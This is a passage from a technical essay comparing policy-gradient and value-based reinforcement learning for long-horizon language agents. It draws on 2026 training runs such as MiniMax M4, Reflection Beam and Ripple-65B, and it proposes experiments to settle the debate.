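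The critics' objection that policy gradients do worse on long tasks also applies to value learning, their proposed replacement. Longer tasks make policy gradients noisier and bootstrapped values more biased, and more data reduces only the noise. ReVal mostly avoids this problem, but only because its intermediate values cancel and it learns from the final reward, as a policy gradient does. The objection does apply to NLAC, and its game of 20 Questions lasts at most 20 turns, too few to test Park's limit of 100.

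Some evidence suggests that language agents have the same problem. In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested PPO's critic on ALFWorld and WebShop. They sampled several actions from the same point in a task, continued from each one several times, and checked whether the critic ranked the actions in the same order as the results. The critic's rankings were less accurate further from the end of the task, and close to chance for the most distant third of situations. Q-learning relies on this ranking. However, early actions may differ little in value when an agent can still recover from a poor one, and then a few continuations can't rank them reliably either.

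### Ways to shorten the chain

If the model writes 50,000 tokens over 200 turns in one attempt, one-step learning on tokens passes value back 50,000 times. Treating each turn as one action reduces this to 200, and also using real rewards from 10 turns at a time reduces it to 20.

In Park and colleagues' robot experiments, these multi-step returns greatly improved results on several tasks and raised the level at which performance plateaued. But they also weaken stitching. In the three-step example, a three-step return from attempt A would give opening the right file a value of 0, because it includes the wrong edit that followed. The method works well only if the stored attempts are nearly optimal over short stretches, which is rarely true of a struggling agent. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that learning from fixed-length segments can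 make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data.

*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) uses multi-step returns as lower bounds on value instead of as targets. In a deterministic task, the best possible value of an action is at least what a stored attempt earned after taking it. Attempt A's zero would then not lower the values of its steps, while a success would still raise the values of all its steps at once. The paper's experiments use standard control policies, not language models.

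Of these remedies, only turn-level actions have been tested much on language models. *ArCHer* (2024) trains a critic on whole messages with TD updates and stored data, but it uses an on-policy policy gradient to train the model's choice of tokens within each message. *Odysseus* (2026) uses a small turn-level critic to train vision-language models to play games for more than 100 turns. It also relies on a policy gradient method, PPO, and the games give frequent rewards, so it doesn't show that off-policy Q-learning would work over that many turns.

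Hierarchical policies shorten the chain for the policy as well as for the values. One part chooses an intermediate goal, and another selects actions to reach it. Park and colleagues' SHARSA proposes several goals by imitating the data and picks the one with the highest value. It was the only approach to make real progress on all four robot tasks, though it did not fully master any of the hardest ones. Park considers two-level hierarchies and multi-step returns incomplete solutions because they shorten the chain only by a constant factor.

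His later post, *RL without TD learning* (2025), proposes divide and conquer instead. This method calculates the value of getting from one state to another from the values of the two halves of the path, and it treats each half the same way. A path of 1,024 steps then needs about 10 levels of prediction instead of 1,024. *GTRL* (2026) combines this idea with TD learning. Both methods apply to tasks where an agent has to reach a specified state. A software agent rarely has such a target, because many different versions of the code may pass the tests.

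## Where the views part: evidence from large training runs

Most of the experiments so far used models small enough for researchers to train several times. Developers usually do the largest runs only once, without a control group, but these runs test the critics' predictions on real agents. Critics predict that long attempts will take so much compute that developers have to reuse old ones, and that policy gradients will fail as tasks get longer. MiniMax, Reflection, Thinking Machines Lab and Ricursive Intelligence described large runs in the last three months of 2026, and their accounts provide evidence about both predictions.

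### How MiniMax trained M4

M4, which MiniMax released in December 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion are active for each token. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes reinforcement learning at this size on a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, with a context window of 1 million tokens. The first version of the Forge system, which trained the earlier M2.5, handled contexts of up to 200,000 tokens. MiniMax reports that M4's reinforcement learning used 20 percent as much compute as its pre-training.

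The window grew fivefold, but the objective stayed the same. Both models use CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimization), a policy gradient of MiniMax's own. 雷峰网's *中国模型的大规模 RL 终于跑通了*, an article on the Chinese technology site also known as Leiphone, summarizes how M4's technical report describes it. CISPO gives each token a capped importance weight and divides by the number of tokens. In outline, the update is

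$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |\tau_i|} \sum_i \sum_k \min(\rho_{i,k},\, C)\, A_{i,k}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,k} \mid h_{i,k}).$$

CISPO combines truncated importance sampling with DAPO's averaging over all tokens. Suppose a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10 at sampling time and now has 0.15. Its ratio of 1.5 is above PPO's usual limit of 1.2, so PPO ignores the token. With a cap of 2, CISPO keeps the token and gives it a weight of 1.5. If the ratio were 10, the weight would be 2.

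As with DAPO, one very long attempt can dominate a batch. Leiphone's description of the algorithm includes no critic. M4's length penalty compares each attempt with others in its group, so MiniMax apparently still samples several attempts per prompt.

M4's reinforcement learning also uses FP4, a 4-bit number format, which causes a problem similar to the one Hugging Face's engineers found with BF16. FP4 has no value between 1 and 1.5. If an update raises a weight from 1.00 to 1.02, ordinary rounding returns it to 1, and the rollout engine never receives the change. MiniMax's remedies include random rounding, which in this example would give 1.5 with 4 percent probability and 1 otherwise, averaging 1.02. This makes individual weights less accurate but preserves small updates on average. MiniMax also adjusted a stabilizing constant in AdamW, the optimizer for the embeddings and a few other parts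 of the model, so that very weak gradients wouldn't add up to a drift over a long run.

The length penalty covers both reasoning tokens and turns. A penalty on tokens alone can teach a model to write less per turn but call more tools, which may take longer overall. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, the joint penalty cut total output by about 20 percent, and the model did better on the tasks.

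MiniMax's history fits Lambert's view that frontier reinforcement learning is mostly about engineering, stability and throughput. In 凤凰网科技's *闫俊杰亮相伙伴日，首度揭秘M4突破真相、MiniMax“重生故事* (2026), a Chinese news report on a company event, founder Yan Junjie describes rebuilding about 80 percent of MiniMax's infrastructure over the past year, a period that included the disappointing M3. MiniMax kept CISPO through the rebuilding. Much of the new work dealt with failures that no training objective could prevent, such as a whole run being interrupted by a crashed processor or by one broken environment among a million. Lambert adds that the learning signal also matters, but that it comes mostly from how training data is chosen and built.

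### The other three runs

Reflection's Beam has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per token. Its training run comprised more than 100 million attempts over four weeks, or about 3.6 million a day. Performance kept rising as the run used more compute, according to a Korean PyTorch forum summary of Reflection's announcement, *Reflection AI, 활성 23B로 추론 연산을 줄인 501B 오픈 웨이트 모델 Beam* (2026). Deutscher (2026) reports in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* that Reflection has since released the weights and post-training recipes.

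Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) credits the 594-billion-parameter model's gains partly to "a large, unified RL run", whereas MiniMax trained 28 specialist models and merged them. Lambert estimates that Inkling 2 Small's reinforcement learning used 2,048 GPUs for nine days, or about 0.44 million GPU-hours. That is a sixteenth of Beam's total, but by his estimate still about four times the GPU-hours used for Inkling 2 Small's pre-training.

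Ricursive Intelligence's Ripple-65B is a dense model, so the training and inference engines can't select different experts for the same token. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* lists three parts of its training method: truncated importance sampling, score centering and a length penalty. The first two work better together than separately on stale data, at least in the number-puzzle experiments of Li, Zhou and Lan.

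In the table below, a dash marks a missing detail, which the developer may have published elsewhere.

| Model | Amount of reinforcement learning | Context limit | Algorithm | Off-policy data | Remedies and stability measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | Millions of samples a day | 200,000 tokens | CISPO | Asynchronous; maximum lag — | Capped weights; limits on how far short attempts can get ahead |
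| MiniMax M4 | 20% of pre-training compute | 1 million tokens | CISPO, then distillation from specialists | Lag —; 4-bit arithmetic adds mismatch | Capped weights, random rounding, penalty on tokens and turns, fault tolerance |
| Beam | More than 100 million attempts; 7.1 million GPU-hours | — | — | — | — |
| Inkling 2 Small | 0.44 million GPU-hours | — | — | — | — |
| Ripple-65B | 1.4 million attempts | 1 million tokens for the model; length of training attempts not stated | Policy gradient | Lag not stated | Capped weights, score centering, length penalty |

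Thinking Machines Lab may also use score centering. Lambert lists StableReinforce, a method on the company's training service Tinker, among the methods that use it. But the company may not have trained Inkling 2 Small with the same method it offers to customers.

### Are attempts scarce enough to require reuse?

Reflection used 7.1 million GPU-hours for 100 million attempts, or about four GPU-minutes per attempt, including the training computation. This average does not rule out a few very long attempts, which are the ones critics worry about.

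Ricursive makes nearly the opposite claim, that Ripple needed few attempts. It reports on its page that the model scored 80.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, with 1.4 million attempts, "roughly 70x fewer rollouts than Reflection Beam". The ratio is correct, since Beam's 100 million attempts are about 71 times as many, and Beam scored slightly lower, at 80.1. Beam would have generated 1.4 million attempts in less than ten hours.

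But the ratio doesn't show that Ricursive's algorithm is 70 times as efficient. Beam's total covers its whole run, while the comparison uses a single benchmark, on which Beam may have come close to its final score much earlier. Ripple also uses 65 billion parameters per token and Beam only 23 billion, so if their attempts were equally long, Beam used about 25 times as much compute to generate them. Ripple's run started from what Ricursive calls a strong supervised checkpoint, so some of the learning had already happened.

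The number of attempts is a poor guide to the result. According to Raschka's *inkling architecture benchmark notes*, the first Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model from July 2026, learned from more than 30 million attempts. Ricursive gives its Terminal-Bench score as 63.8. These models differ in so many ways that we can't use their scores to work out how much an extra million attempts improves performance.

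The choice of tasks probably explains much of Ripple's efficiency. Ricursive matched the tasks to the model's abilities and added harder ones as the model improved. If a model succeeds half the time, 99 percent of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures. At the 0.7 percent success rate of the 500-step example, only 5 percent do. Better task selection could therefore make about 20 times as many groups useful without reusing old attempts, which Ricursive does not mention doing.

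Developers can also make fresh attempts cheaper. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to do research that can take hundreds of searches per attempt. On the live web, each search costs money and takes time, and once training reaches the search provider's rate limit, adding processors no longer speeds it up. They therefore built a simulation in which all training searches use a local copy of web pages. To create it, an existing agent explores a collection of documents and writes questions with a way to check the answers. The system then predicts what a model working on those questions might search for and downloads the relevant pages once.

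The simulation cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52 and the average wait for search results from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds per attempt. The model's accuracy on live web searches was 27.5 percent before training, 35.4 percent after training on the live web, and 38.2 percent after training in simulation instead, so it learned at least as well from the simulated attempts. A weaker search tool even helped, because the model learned to search more persistently.

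This removes the cost of running the environment, but not the cost of generating the model's own tokens. It also works only if developers can copy the environment. A local collection of web pages is a good substitute for a search engine, but a simulated test suite would have to predict whether new code works, which is what the real tests check.

Reuse can be worthwhile even without scarcity, though. Suppose generation takes 90 percent of the compute, about the share of training time that Baidu gave for ERNIE 5.0. A second update on the same attempts then takes a tenth of the compute needed to generate new attempts and learn from them once, so it is worthwhile if it brings more than a tenth of the progress. But in Pu and colleagues' AppWorld runs, a second update from each batch lowered the final score. The harm from reuse mattered more there than the compute needed for an attempt, and off-policy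 regression is meant to remove that harm.

One experiment could settle most of this disagreement. Researchers would start every run from the same checkpoint, on the same agent tasks and with the same total budget for processors and tools. Some runs would train with a policy gradient on fresh attempts only. Others would use a method such as OAPL, with two, four or eight updates per attempt. Researchers would then repeat the runs with a higher price for tool calls. If the critics are right, reusing attempts should give better results once each attempt is expensive enough, and developers could compare that price with the cost of an attempt on their own tasks.

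### Do policy gradients fail at the longest horizons?

M4 is strong evidence against a simple version of this prediction. MiniMax raised the context limit from 200,000 tokens to 1 million and kept a policy gradient with per-token weights. The classical bound on the error from such weights grows with the square of length, so it becomes 25 times looser for attempts that fill the window. Training still worked, which is another reason not to treat that bound as a forecast. MiniMax doesn't seem to have reached a limit either. 有机大橘子 (2026) reports in *测了两天，简单来说一说MiniMax M4吧*, a review on the Chinese site Huxiu, that the company plans to raise reinforcement learning compute from 20 to 50 percent of pre-training compute.

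But a context window is only an upper limit, and most training attempts may have been much shorter. The same caution applies to MiniMax's best-known demonstration, in which M4 started with an empty folder and built a desktop web browser. According to 凤凰网科技, it worked for 24 hours, made more than 4,000 tool calls and wrote about 120,000 lines of code. To have an even chance of finishing 4,000 steps, an agent can average at most one fatal mistake in about 5,800 steps, so M4 must be able to repair many of its errors. We can't tell from the demonstration how often M4 would succeed, or whether it ever trained on tasks of that length.

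A four-week synchronous run trained directly on day-long attempts would have time for only 28 updates. An asynchronous run that updated every 10 minutes would have a lag of 144 updates by the end of each attempt, more than twice the lag of 64 at which REINFORCE Zero still learned to use tools. Loading new weights during an attempt would reduce the lag for its later tokens, but the reward would still arrive a day after the first decision.

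MiniMax also shortens the horizon when it merges its 28 trained specialists into one student model. It does this by on-policy distillation, with each specialist as the teacher in its own domain. (Lambert notes that DeepSeek V4, Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models use this technique too.) According to 雷峰网, the student first learns from short opening segments of its attempts, and MiniMax lengthens the segments once training at the current length converges. On three agent benchmarks, the student matched or slightly beat the specialists, using about 40 percent of the GPU-hours that full-length training would have taken. MiniMax also lowered the optimizer's momentum from 0.95 to 0.80, so that each step averages over roughly the last five gradients instead of the last 20.

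This result partly supports the critics. Training at full length from the start was wasteful even though every token was graded separately, and a single final reward gives much less guidance. The length penalties for M4 and Ripple offer similar support. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that Reflection also trained Beam to finish tasks in fewer tokens, though mainly to make the model cheaper to use. Developers still use the policy gradient, but they avoid applying it over more tokens than necessary.

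M4 still trails the best closed models on long software tasks. It scores 44.0 on the SWE-Marathon benchmark, against 73.3 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to *MiniMax M4 출시* (2026), another post on the Korean PyTorch forum. A failing policy gradient could produce such a gap, but so could less compute, weaker pre-training or worse training tasks. Anthropic may well use a policy gradient itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google probably have the most experience with long tasks, but they disclose little about their training algorithms. Lambert cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that reinforcement learning and other post-training took up 55 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in late 2026, up from 5 percent in early 2024.

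The public record also favors whatever method developers already use. Companies announce a model after a training run has worked and seldom describe the runs that collapsed, so a policy gradient could fail half the time at a million tokens and only its successes would be public. Few developers have tried off-policy methods at this scale, so the lack of successes there is weak evidence against them. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on the kind of squared loss described earlier, and Databricks used OAPL for search attempts of up to 200 steps, but neither comes close to the length of M4's browser demonstration.

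Researchers would need tasks like those of Kim and colleagues, where each step stays equally hard as the number of steps grows, to test whether length itself makes policy gradients fail. They could raise the number of steps from 50 to several thousand turns and use aligned engines throughout, so that rounding errors couldn't cause a collapse. They would compare policy gradients with and without a critic, off-policy regression and turn-level Q-learning, starting from the same checkpoint and using equal compute. They would have to tune each method separately, run it with several random seeds and publish every failed run. If policy gradients are the problem, their gains over the starting model should shrink faster than those of the other methods as tasks get longer. If all the methods decline together, the likelier cause is too few successes to learn from.
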